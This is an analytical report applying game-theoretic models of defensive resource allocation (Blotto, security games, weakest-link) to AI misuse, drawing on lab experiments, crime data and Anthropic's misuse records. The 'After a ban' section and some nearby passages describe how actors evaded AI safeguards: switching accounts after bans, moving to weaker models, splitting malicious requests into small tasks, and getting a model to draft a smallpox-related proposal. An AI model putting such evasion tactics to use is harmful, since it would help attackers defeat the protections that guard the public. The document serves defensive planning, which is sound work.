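How well a division of defensive effort works depends on how attackers respond to it. The models assume that attackers find their best response, or at least learn it. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption in experiments with volunteers and in records of terrorism and crime, and AI companies now publish accounts of the misuse they catch.

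### People playing Blotto

Arad and Rubinstein, in *Multi-Dimensional Iterative Reasoning in Action*, ran an online Blotto tournament with 6,533 people, of whom 4,605 were students in game theory classes in 25 countries and 1,928 were readers of an Israeli business newspaper. Each person divided 120 troops once among six equal battlefields, and a program matched that allocation against the others. The winners' names were announced, but they won no money.

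About 11% of the players put 20 troops on every battlefield. This was the most popular allocation, but it did poorly, winning an average of 2.3 battlefields among the students and 2.1 among the readers. A similar number of players put 30 troops on each of four battlefields and none on the other two, and won about 2.9 on average. The allocation 2-31-31-31-23-2 came first in both groups, with an average of about 3.8 wins. It beats an even split on four battlefields and 30-30-30-30-0-0 on five. The newspaper reader who chose it expected some people to leave a single troop on the battlefields they had given up, and so left two.

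In equilibrium, every allocation that people use would score about the same. The scores here differed, so play was far from equilibrium. A tied battlefield counted as lost for both sides, and *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* notes that the standard solution doesn't cover that rule. But scores should be equal in equilibrium under any tie rule.

Arad and Rubinstein suggest that people facing some 250 million possible allocations decide one feature at a time, such as how many battlefields to reinforce or whether to use round numbers, rather than trying to compare the allocations. In *Multi-dimensional reasoning in competitive resource allocation games*, Arad and Penczynski had players discuss their choices in teams of two and analysed the messages. The vast majority reasoned this way. Habit also mattered. Although the third and last battlefields were worth the same, 11%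 of the students put nothing on the third and 22% put nothing on the last.

These people played once, without practice. *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2011) reports an experiment in which 128 students each played 30 rounds and were paid for every win. One player in each pair had 200 tokens and the other had 120, the same ratio as 100 to 60 in the running example, and they competed over eight equal boxes. In half the rounds, the player who put more tokens in a box won it. In the other half, each player's chance of winning a box equalled their share of the tokens in it.

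| Rule | Weaker player's predicted share | Weaker player's actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Larger amount wins | 30% | 29% |
| Chance equals share of effort | 37.5% | 36% |

When the larger amount won the box, the weaker players often left some boxes empty and the stronger players often put something in all of them, as in the Lotto solution. The match in average winnings is weaker evidence than it seems. If the stronger player follows the theory and draws each amount evenly between 0 and 50, the weaker player wins 2.4 of the eight boxes on average, or 30%, with any split that puts no more than 50 in a box.

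Chowdhury and colleagues also checked whether players were predictable. When students met a new opponent each round, the amount they put in a box in one round helped predict the amount they put there in the next. When they kept the same opponent, the pattern weakened, and among the weaker players it disappeared. People seem to randomise better when an opponent can exploit their habits. The Los Angeles police also had predictable habits before they began using a program to schedule their checkpoints.

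*Majoritarian Blotto contests with asymmetric battlefields* describes an experiment in which battlefields have unequal values and a side needs a majority of the total value to win. Where the values differed most, players gave the most valuable battlefield more than its proportional share, which agrees with the theory for that game. A planner who gives the most harmful channel extra weight is therefore not necessarily making a mistake, but the right amount depends on how losses across channels combine.

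### Attacking one target or all of them

The weakest-link models predict that the attacker strikes at most one target when the larger effort always wins, and makes a small attack on every target when luck also affects the outcome. In *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018) tested both predictions on 96 students in a game with four targets. The defender earned 200 units for holding all four, the attacker earned 40 or 80 for taking at least one, and both paid for the effort they used.

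When the larger amount always won, the attackers behaved as predicted. When luck also affected the outcome, they still attacked at most one target more than half the time, and all four less than a quarter of the time. An earlier version of the paper (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2010) reported that attackers chose a single target almost 45% of the time under the rule with luck. The later figure may be higher because it also counts rounds with no attack.

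Concentrating on one target was a mistake for attackers under the luck rule. With the attacker's prize at 40, in theory the defender puts 16.1 units on each target and the attacker puts 3.2. An attack spread this way succeeds 52% of the time, compared with 44% if the attacker puts the same total on one target. Kovenock and colleagues think attackers concentrate because it feels natural when one success is enough.

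When the attacker's prize doubled, attackers spent more and won more often, while defenders spent less, as both models predict. Both sides spent more than the equilibrium amounts, which is common in experiments where players can choose how much to spend. An even defence is still the right plan, but anyone reading the logs should know that real attackers may leave three channels quiet and attack only the fourth more often than the theory predicts.

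### When attackers move and when they stop

Attackers in laboratory experiments cannot switch to targets outside the experiment, but attackers in the field may respond to better protection by moving to another target (displacement) or by giving up. American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in early 1973, which provides a well-known test of how terrorists respond. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Walter Enders and Todd Sandler studied quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, using a statistical method that tracks how several kinds of attack rise and fall together.

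After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but other kinds of hostage-taking, which the detectors could not prevent, increased. Similarly, after security at American embassies was strengthened, attacks on the buildings fell and assassinations rose. A study that counted only hijackings would have overstated the benefit of the detectors. Whether they reduced total harm depends on how harmful the attacks that replaced hijackings were by comparison.

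Ordinary crime moves less when some targets are protected. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular places or objects harder to attack, with 574 observations of what happened to crime outside the project. Crime had moved in 26% of the observations. In 27%, the protection had spread instead, so that crime also fell in places or among targets the project didn't cover. In the 13 studies that allowed a net effect to be calculated, the amount of crime that moved nearby tended to be smaller than the reduction the project achieved.

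One explanation for the spreading is that offenders don't know exactly where the new protection ends. Evaluations mostly measure crime near the protected place, so they would miss a burglar who turned to online fraud.

The security game can represent both outcomes. Suppose an attacker values A at 10 and B at 6, and the defender covers A half the time, which reduces the expected value of attacking it to 5. If an attack uses resources worth 3, the attacker gains more by moving to B. If it uses resources worth 7, neither target is worth attacking and the attacker stops. Displacement is therefore likely when the attacker has a strong goal, a second method that serves it almost as well, and the skill to use that method. A terrorist organisation often meets all three conditions, while an opportunistic thief may meet none.

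With AI misuse, changing models can take a few minutes, while changing channels takes new skills, although AI models now supply part of them.

### Why most weak targets escape

The weakest-link model can't explain why most internet users get through the year unharmed even though huge numbers of people use weak passwords or security questions that a stranger could answer. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), argue that a large-scale attacker faces something closer to total effort than to a weakest link, because the attack has to pay on average over everyone the attacker tries. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

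A made-up example shows how this protects people. Suppose it costs an attacker $5 to research one person, and one person in 100 has a weakness worth $200. Among a million people, 10,000 would each yield a $195 profit. But the attacker can't tell who they are, so researching people at random brings in an average of $2 each, a loss of $3 after the research cost. Nobody attacks, and the 10,000 weak accounts stay safe.

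The protection disappears if research becomes cheap. At $1 a person, the attack makes an average profit of $1, and all 10,000 people are exposed even though their own security hasn't changed. If half of them then fix the weakness, the average gain before costs falls to $1 and the attack only breaks even, so each person who fixes it helps protect the others.

AI lowers this cost. Anthropic makes the same economic argument in its September 2026 report on misuse: AI reduces the labour each campaign needs but leaves the possible gains largely unchanged, so targets that were barely worth attacking become worthwhile. In one of its cases, a French-speaking criminal used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search their code for passwords and keys. An attacker who can do that no longer has to guess which targets are weak. Another criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four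 days, using the same technique with small changes.

Florêncio and Herley's argument does not apply to an attacker who wants one particular victim. A spy who wants one minister's email will pay to research that minister, and can then get in through any weak password or careless assistant.

### Misuse in Anthropic's records

Anthropic's report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Six of its seven areas are familiar kinds of misuse, and the seventh is unauthorised *distillation*, in which a company trains its own model on answers from someone else's model.

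| Area | Cases with their own account | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 10 | A consultant built a system for Mali's intelligence service to monitor about 25 million SIM cards |
| Influence operations | 9 | A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | A group in Yemen wrote guidance software for a rocket and test-fired it, apparently without success |
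| Cyberattacks | 5 | A student group in China searched for unknown software flaws around the clock |
| Biology | 5 | A researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals |
| Distillation | 7 companies | Alibaba's operators exchanged over 151 million messages with Claude in three months |
| Fraud | 1 | A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps with AI personas |

Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical, so these counts don't measure how common each kind of misuse is and don't support putting ten analysts on surveillance for every one on fraud. The single fraud case involved 4,700 AI personas and at least 25,000 people in two weeks, which is more victims than many of the other operations had.

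At least five of the actors worked in more than one area. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic ran propaganda through a radio station and kept files on opposition politicians. A Chinese contractor tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria while planning a campaign to discredit Uyghur journalists. One Iranian account tracked American warships and wrote software for domestic surveillance. Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into companies for ransom, and one of them also sold stolen payment cards.

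State-linked actors combined surveillance with propaganda or military work, and criminals combined different ways of making money. None of the five biology cases includes misuse in another area, apart from the tricks the users needed to get access to Claude. These cases give little support to the model of one attacker choosing freely among all channels, or to the idea that every attacker stays in one.

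Many of these people also did legitimate work. A Kenyan operator who produced batches of 50 fake political tweets used the same template to advertise shops. Members of a Russian team that wrote software for attack drones used eight of their nine accounts only for ordinary freelance jobs. They could put their effort to other uses, as in the version of Blotto where each side keeps the value of the resources it does not use. Making misuse harder may therefore send them back to their legitimate customers.

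Anthropic found a mixture of ransom, card sales and resold access, which is consistent with OpenAI's description of scammers who switch methods. Both companies also saw only part of each operation, so neither alone can tell how much effort an attacker spends, or where. The Russian operatives whom OpenAI banned used tools besides ChatGPT, and the dating studio used Claude for conversation, another company's small model for suggested replies and a third model for pictures.

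### What the cases can't show

Anthropic finds the misuse cases it reports through its own detection tools, its enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Its reports leave out attackers who avoid all of these and people who read about the safeguards and never tried, so the reports don't measure deterrence. If a company improves its detection of influence operations, its next report may contain more of them even if the true number has fallen.

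A company also has its own reasons for choosing which cases to report. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), the report came out while the company was planning to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety concerns. The seven companies it accuses of distillation are its competitors. This doesn't make the cases false, but a count by an outside body would be better evidence for dividing a budget.

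Anthropic also analysed a wider sample of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This sample is closer to ordinary misuse, though it includes only the people the company caught. In biology, the company examined 30 days of use by institutions linked to hostile states and found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. An analyst in that channel therefore spends much of the day clearing innocent people, and the basic Blotto and security games don't account for this work.

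Harm is even harder to estimate from the cases. Anthropic can see an influence operation while someone is preparing it, but loses sight of it once the material is published. Most of the content it traced drew little or no real audience. The widest reach came through state broadcasters, which already had listeners.

### After a ban

Many of Anthropic's accounts end with a ban and don't report what the actor did next. Four of them go further:

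| Actor | Obstacle | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of a platform for virologists | Bans, and the loss of the relays that hid their location | Returned within days, later used new identities, and sent questions that Claude would refuse to more permissive models |
| Alibaba | A ban on nearly 5,000 accounts | Switched to a second set of accounts |
| The Chinese AI company Zhipu | Strong cyber safeguards on the Fable model | Moved to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model |
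| The bird flu researcher | Classifiers on the stronger models | Worked for weeks with two of the weakest |

All of these actors kept the same aim but switched accounts or models, which is the form of displacement that takes the least effort. Zhipu's staff chose their new targets specifically because they judged the safeguards weaker, as the security game predicts for an attacker who compares defences before striking.

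The researcher's case resembles the crime studies in which defences displaced less crime than they prevented. Anthropic estimates that the two weak models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, much less than a stronger model could have given. That difference was the benefit of the safeguards. But the safeguards have gaps. A customer of another reseller got Claude Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the proposal concerned weakening the virus.

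Attackers also make smaller changes, such as rewording a request or splitting it into pieces. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but the safeguards performed less consistently when the same person spread the work over many small tasks. Account bans don't stop such attempts until someone connects the pieces, and one operator in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to make that harder.

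Some bans came too late to have much effect. The Malian system runs on the government's own computers with a local AI model, so closing the consultant's account stopped further design work but not the surveillance. The Yemeni group had already built a simulation tool that works without Claude.

### Criminals, states and lone actors

Most criminals an AI company faces fit a model in which harms add up and each extra unit of defence helps a little. They seek profit from many victims and switch to another profitable method when one stops making money. The defender should therefore divide effort so that marginal returns are equal across channels, and focus more on reducing the attacker's average profit than on closing any single gap. Making new accounts expensive can therefore be worth more than catching a few extra scams.

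The criminals' victims face a different, weakest-link problem, where one failure can expose the whole system. In one intrusion by the ShinyHunters affiliates, a single key stolen from a developer led to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The company whose AI the attacker uses can do little about this weakness beyond shortening the attack.

State intelligence services most resemble the attacker in a security game, who studies the defence before attacking. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until it went undetected. The group also planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations, so it doesn't fit the standard assumption of a single attack. A Blotto model, in which each side divides a budget across battlefields, better describes an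 attacker with many simultaneous targets, and the defender's best plan may depend on whether the attacker can see it.

The models matter most for dividing effort when attackers switch channels in response to better defences, and this is where there is the least evidence. The state-linked actors who worked in several areas seem to have done so in parallel, as parts of one job. Anthropic describes none that switched from hacking to propaganda, or from either to biology, because a defence had improved. The terrorists Enders and Sandler studied did change methods, so switching is possible, but how often it happens with AI is unknown.

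Lone actors vary too much for one model. One French-speaking hacktivist attacked political parties, media and research groups in Europe, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets in a campaign run on stolen access keys. This person was motivated by a cause and was unlikely to switch to fraud when a party improved its website's security. For a company dividing effort among channels, such an attacker resembles a fixed hazard, because defending one channel doesn't increase the danger in the others. The hacktivist could still pick the weakest party or newspaper among the targets that fit the cause.

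Lone actors planning mass murder are the most worrying kind and the kind we have the least evidence about. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how particular mistakes by defenders (AI developers, distributors and governments) could contribute to a first major attack with cyber, biological or chemical means. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that later events could prove wrong, but for now it is a forecast and not a record of behaviour. Until there are cases to study, the reason to use a weakest-link model here is that one successful attack would be a disaster, whatever the attacker's habits.

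Sorting attackers into these groups is also getting harder. Anthropic says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because lone individuals now run campaigns that used to need a team. Among the 832 banned accounts, it found that high-risk actors differed from low-risk ones in how well they orchestrated the AI's work, and no longer in technical skill. A defender who wants to choose a model by type of attacker will therefore often have to start from the attacker's goal, which may become clear only late in the investigation.

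## The models applied to AI misuse, and the assumptions that fail

A planner often has to divide effort before knowing which kind of attacker will turn up, so it helps to know how much the models' results differ when they use the same facts. The formulas below are published, but the harm values for channels A, B and C (10, 6 and 4) and the budgets are invented, and no publication reports the resulting splits and losses. The closest published work is Kim and colleagues' plan for assigning reviewers, which gives no numbers. Paarporn and Marden's list of areas where researchers have applied Blotto games does not include AI misuse.

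### One example, four answers

| Rule | A | B | C | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotto game | 50% | 30% | 20% | The attacker also spreads its effort, and the larger amount wins each channel |
| Security game, one team | 61% | 35% | 3% | The attacker sees the plan and strikes once, where it gains most |
| Square-root rule, 10 units | 44% | 32% | 24% | The threat doesn't react, and each extra unit helps less |
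| Weakest link | 33% | 33% | 33% | One breach anywhere is a total loss |

In the Lotto game, both sides spread their effort in proportion to value. In the security game, the defender must first reduce the attacker's expected payoff from the most valuable channel, and channel C, the least valuable, needs almost no cover. Under the square-root rule, the first units of effort in any channel do the most good, which shifts effort towards the smaller channels. The weakest-link rule does not use the harm values.

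The security-game split also depends on the budget. With half a team it is 88/12/0, and with two teams it is 40/34/26, close to the square-root rule. The choice of model therefore matters most when the defender is short of staff.

Ordinary risk management follows the first row. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the international standard ISO 31000, which advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood and impact and to divide effort in proportion to expected harm. That is poor advice against an attacker who reads the plan and strikes once, as the security game showed.

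### If channel A could kill very many people

Now suppose a breach in A causes 100 units of harm instead of 10.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotto game | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| Security game | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Square-root rule | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Weakest link | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Three of the rules now give A at least four-fifths of the effort. Changing one number moved the splits more than changing the rule did.

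The next table shows how much extra expected harm mistakes cause compared with the best plan. The square-root rule is best in the "gradual returns" setting. In the security game, the attacker knows the true values.

| Mistake | True value of A | Cost with gradual returns | Cost in the security game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right values, split in proportion to them | 100 | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| Right values, split that is best in the other setting | 100 | 1.4 | 14.4 |
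| Equal thirds | 100 | 9.3 | 61 |
| Right rule, but A valued at 10 | 100 | 5.1 | 33 |
| Right rule, but A valued at 100 | 10 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Misjudging the value of A is usually worse than choosing the wrong model. The exception is dividing effort into equal thirds, which does badly because it ignores the channels' values. When A really is worth 10, the penalty for using a wrong rule is at most 2.8.

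Underestimating A also leads to a much larger loss than overestimating it. The loss is three times as large with gradual returns and 18 times as large in the security game. In the Lotto game, the loss is 27 from underestimating A and 2.7 from overestimating it. A planner who overestimates A neglects B and C, which can lose only 10 units between them, while a planner who underestimates A leaves up to 100 units exposed.

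This supports putting a lot of effort into a channel that might be catastrophic, even when it probably isn't. Suppose there is a 10% chance that A is worth 100, and otherwise it is worth 10. With gradual returns, the best plan uses the average value, 19, and gives A 54% of the effort instead of 44%. In the security game, once the chance that A is worth 100 exceeds about 6%, the best plan is to treat that value as certain and put 94% of the effort into A.

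This argument works for any number, however weak the evidence, so a team that wants a larger budget has a reason to overstate the possible harm. With gradual returns and 10 units, A takes the whole budget once someone values it above 726. If A's true value is 10, that plan loses 6.5 more than the best one, which is worse than the 5.1 lost by underestimating A in the table.

The planner can guard against false alarms by setting a minimum for the other channels. If the planner keeps one unit each for B and C and puts eight into A, the extra harm caused by a false alarm falls from 6.5 to 1.7. If the alarm is right and A is worth 1,000, this minimum raises total harm by 15%.

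Planners can also guard against exaggeration by working out what a disaster would require. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines an attack that causes $100 billion in damage. About 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week, which is four orders of magnitude more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. Such an attack is possible, but a planner who included the $100 billion loss without giving it a very low probability would exaggerate the risk.

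### Published estimates of the harm

The best estimates of total harm are for cybercrime. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) puts the damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* attributes about $200 billion to individuals' direct losses, another $200 billion to businesses' losses and response costs, and $100 billion to extra spending on defence. These figures come from victim surveys and security spending because most victims never report their losses.

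*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much harm AI could add. For each kind of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm that would occur without AI. It estimates that if the public could use a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, the extra harm would be about $68 billion a year. Common crime such as phishing, fraudulent business emails and ordinary malware accounts for 73% of that. Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs themselves and call them illustrative, and they adjusted the harm from each kind of attack so that the total came to $500 billion. Common crime's large share is therefore an assumption of the model rather than a finding.

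Two other studies of cyber misuse also estimate higher risk with AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found higher risk with the AI of the time in seven of nine scenarios. In a small survey for GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, experts and forecasters roughly tripled their estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write elite exploits.

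Estimated fraud losses are far higher than reported ones. *What a fool I was* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) gives a record $15.9 billion in reported scam losses and estimates of upwards of $500 billion a year, although the two figures may not cover the same victims. The part that involves AI is even less certain. The FBI first counted it in its report on 2025 and found 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The bureau warned that these figures could be too low. It had confirmed the use of AI in only $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

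There are no losses to count in biology, so researchers build the estimate from parts. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. He estimates how many people could make such a virus, how many of them would escape detection, how many would try, how often an attack would spread, and how many people would die. In his main scenario, AI teaches laboratory skills and helps plan the attack, which raises the number of people able to carry it out from 89,000 to 981,000 and the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000. Reviewers' median estimate was 8,000.

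A larger survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gave similar probabilities for any human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

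The answer may be poorly known despite agreement on the median. Anterola and colleagues judged the evidence on biology too thin to support any figure. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet, but an attack also needs materials and practical skill. Opinions on the worst cases can differ widely. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, in 2022 the median biosecurity expert gave a 1% chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen, while the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record, gave 0.01%.

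Putting these estimates into the three rules that use harm values shows how much the uncertainty matters. Righetti equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion. At that rate, his range for biology runs from $10 billion to about $2.5 trillion a year, with a central value of $117 billion. The calculation also uses Anterola and colleagues' figures of $50 billion for common cybercrime, including much online fraud, and $18 billion for advanced intrusions. The table gives the share of effort that biology would get.

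| Yearly harm from biology | Lotto game | Security game | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 13% | 0% | 18% |
| $117 billion | 63% | 70% | 53% |
| $2.5 trillion | 97% | 98% | 95% |

The estimates describe different hypothetical AI models, so none of these shares is a recommendation. But within a row, the shares differ by at most 18 percentage points between rules, while moving from the lowest estimate to the highest changes the share under every rule by more than 75 points. Better evidence about biological risk would therefore help a planner more than a better game-theoretic model.

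Influence operations are missing from the table because nobody has published a comparable figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI use for manipulation is documented but not yet widespread, and that systematic data on AI-assisted fraud remain limited. Surveys can fill the gap only roughly. When Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts for their three greatest concerns, 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks and 22% chose disinformation and influence. A planner who used these percentages as values would divide effort almost evenly between the two, but the question did not ask about expected harm.

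### Effort that cannot move, and effort that serves every channel

The rules treat effort as one budget that can go anywhere. But a virologist can't test cyber defences, and hiring a new specialist may take months. Suppose a defender has hired equal numbers of specialists for A, B and C, and none can switch. While A is worth 10, this split does only 0.2 worse than the best plan with gradual returns. If A turns out to be worth 100, it does 9.3 worse. Fixed skills therefore strengthen the case for hiring early in a channel that might become catastrophic, before attacks there are common.

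Other effort can protect several channels at once. Saeri and colleagues note that protecting a model's weights and filtering its inputs and outputs can in principle reduce many risks. A company that already runs a classifier for biology may be able to extend it to hacking cheaply, because the software and computing systems are in place. It would still need examples of hacking requests and people who can judge them.

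In the example with three channels, a unit of shared effort is worth using if it is more than a third as effective in each channel as a unit of specialised effort. If it is half as effective, ten shared units give every channel the equivalent of five specialised units, and the remaining loss falls from 4.46 to 3.33. If channel A is worth 100, the defender does best with about four shared units and six for A alone, which gives a loss of 14.4, compared with 16.1 without shared effort. Models that leave out shared defences therefore make the split between channels look more important than it is, and lead to too little work on the parts common to all channels.

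### Channels that share causes

The rules also assume that an attacker's success in one channel has no effect on the others. By December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. A jailbreak that works in all three channels exposes 20 units of harm at once, so fixing it can be worth more than any fix confined to channel A.

A successful attack in one channel can also lead to harm in another. Anterola and colleagues give the example of stolen passwords that later let criminals into a company to demand a ransom. Suppose half of the harm in B can happen only after a successful attack in C. With gradual returns, the best split changes from 44/32/24 to 46/25/29. C now gets more than B, although a breach in C does less direct harm. Planners who rank channels only by direct harm will put too little effort into such entry points.

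Dependence between risks also affects estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate this combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. Analysts can still add up expected harm across correlated risks, provided they don't count the same disaster twice.

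The number of routes within a channel also matters. Anterola and colleagues describe a biological attack as a chain in which some stages have several alternatives. If an attacker can try three independent ways to obtain materials, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 27%. A defender who considers only one route will underestimate the risk and overrate a safeguard that closes that route.

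### Costs to legitimate users

None of the four rules includes the harm of blocking honest people. Suppose one request in 100,000 on some subject is malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the honest ones blocks about 530 honest requests for every malicious one. Adding effort can worsen this ratio if it only makes the classifier stricter, or improve it if it makes the classifier more accurate.

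If each unit of effort in B also harms legitimate users by 0.2 units, the best split with gradual returns becomes 48/25/27, and B's share falls by seven points. This correction is probably largest for hacking, because security teams ask many of the same questions as attackers. Anterola and colleagues omitted the help that AI gives defenders from their main estimate. If that help cancelled half the extra harm from common cybercrime, their total would fall from $68 billion to $43 billion. If it cancelled all of that harm, the $18 billion from advanced intrusions would remain.

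A company can let verified security teams use abilities that it blocks for everyone else. This shifts part of the burden from blocked users to the staff who check identities, so the model needs to count staff time too. In biology, fewer legitimate users ask very sensitive questions, but blocking a vaccine researcher can do serious harm. Leaving out staff time and the harm to legitimate users makes a strict filter look better than it is in both channels.

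### What attackers want

The three-channel example gives both sides the same values. This assumption can be very wrong in biology, as Righetti's inputs show. In his scenario, only about 3 in 10 million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try to make a dangerous virus in a given year.

When a single attacker can choose any channel, the correction moves a Lotto defender towards the channel it fears most and a security-game defender towards the one the attacker wants most. Neither shift applies when attackers stay in their own channels, so the planner can treat each group as a separate hazard and use the square-root rule. The value of a channel then has to include the chance that anyone attacks it. A disaster that would cause 10,000 units of harm and has a 1% chance of happening in a year counts as 100. The planner would put all defensive effort into channel A after entering 10,000,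 and none after entering only the harm seen so far.

Averages can still understate the case for protecting A, because society may not recover from a single very large loss. Anyone who wants to account for that should openly raise the value assigned to A, so that others can dispute the amount.

### Channels that nobody has listed

All four rules start with a complete list of channels. Kim and colleagues call this a difficulty for security games, because people can use language models for an open-ended range of tasks and the ways the models fail change quickly. New abilities can also increase the harm expected from an existing channel. Righetti's estimate of expected deaths rose from 14,000 to 50,000 a year when he added AI that helps to identify viruses capable of causing epidemics. His estimate leaves out anthrax and attacks by states.

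Holding some effort in reserve partly solves this problem. Suppose a new channel worth 6 might appear, and the defender can't move effort it has already committed. Keeping two of the 10 units in reserve raises the loss in A, B and C by 0.8. If the new channel appears, the reserve lowers the total loss by 3.2. The reserve is therefore worth keeping if the chance of a new channel is above about 20%. A general investigation team can serve as the reserve with little added loss, because it can work on known channels until a new one appears.

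### Biology and hacking first

AI companies give their most elaborate safeguards to biology and, increasingly, to hacking. The models support the priority for biology if its expected harm is near Righetti's central estimate or higher. The unequal consequences of errors also support it. Evidence also suggests that safeguards in this channel would work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert's estimate of the yearly risk of an epidemic rose to 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make an influenza virus. Protection against jailbreaks, closed model weights and mandatory screening of DNA orders lowered the estimate to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase. Part of that benefit depends on laws and DNA suppliers, so an AI company can't get all of it by spending more on its own safeguards.

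The case for defending against hacking is more mixed. Damage is already large and AI is getting better at intrusions, but restrictions also hurt defenders. Anterola and colleagues argue that public access to the best hacking models would add well over $1 billion of harm a year, even if AI fully offset the damage from common cybercrime. To bring the total below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what it would be with unrestricted public access. This is a target for acceptable risk. The four rules only divide a fixed budget, so a company can't use them to decide when to refuse a release.

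Ignoring the other channels is not justified under any of the models when the first units of effort there are productive. Suppose returns are gradual and channel A, worth 100, has all 10 units. Moving one unit to channel B raises the loss in A by 0.9 and lowers the loss in B by 3. If a company's AI model answers some malicious requests without any jailbreak, as the UK AI Security Institute found, a little work on those requests may prevent more harm than another layer of protection for biology.

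Fraud is the hardest omission to judge. Company frameworks focus on single disasters, while the models are based on total harm. By Anterola and colleagues' figures, common cybercrime, which includes much online fraud, adds more harm than advanced intrusions do. With biology at $117 billion, the square-root rule would give common cybercrime 31% of the effort. But an AI company should count only the harm that its models add and that it can prevent. If that harm were closer to the $893 million in the FBI's count, the rule would give fraud nothing. The published evidence is compatible with both answers, because the FBI's figure covers only the complaints it received and the larger figure comes from assumed inputs.

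Banks, telephone companies and the police also work against fraud, which lowers the return on an AI company's effort if they would stop the same scams. Unlike the company, however, they can't see a scammer's conversations with its chatbot. The company may also give fraud low priority because the victims bear most of the losses. The models can't separate these explanations without data on how much fraud an extra investigator prevents.

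Influence operations lack even a rough range of harm to use in the models. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in the same year that Google added harmful manipulation. Either decision could be right under the square-root rule, depending on how heavily one weighs damage to an election or to public trust.
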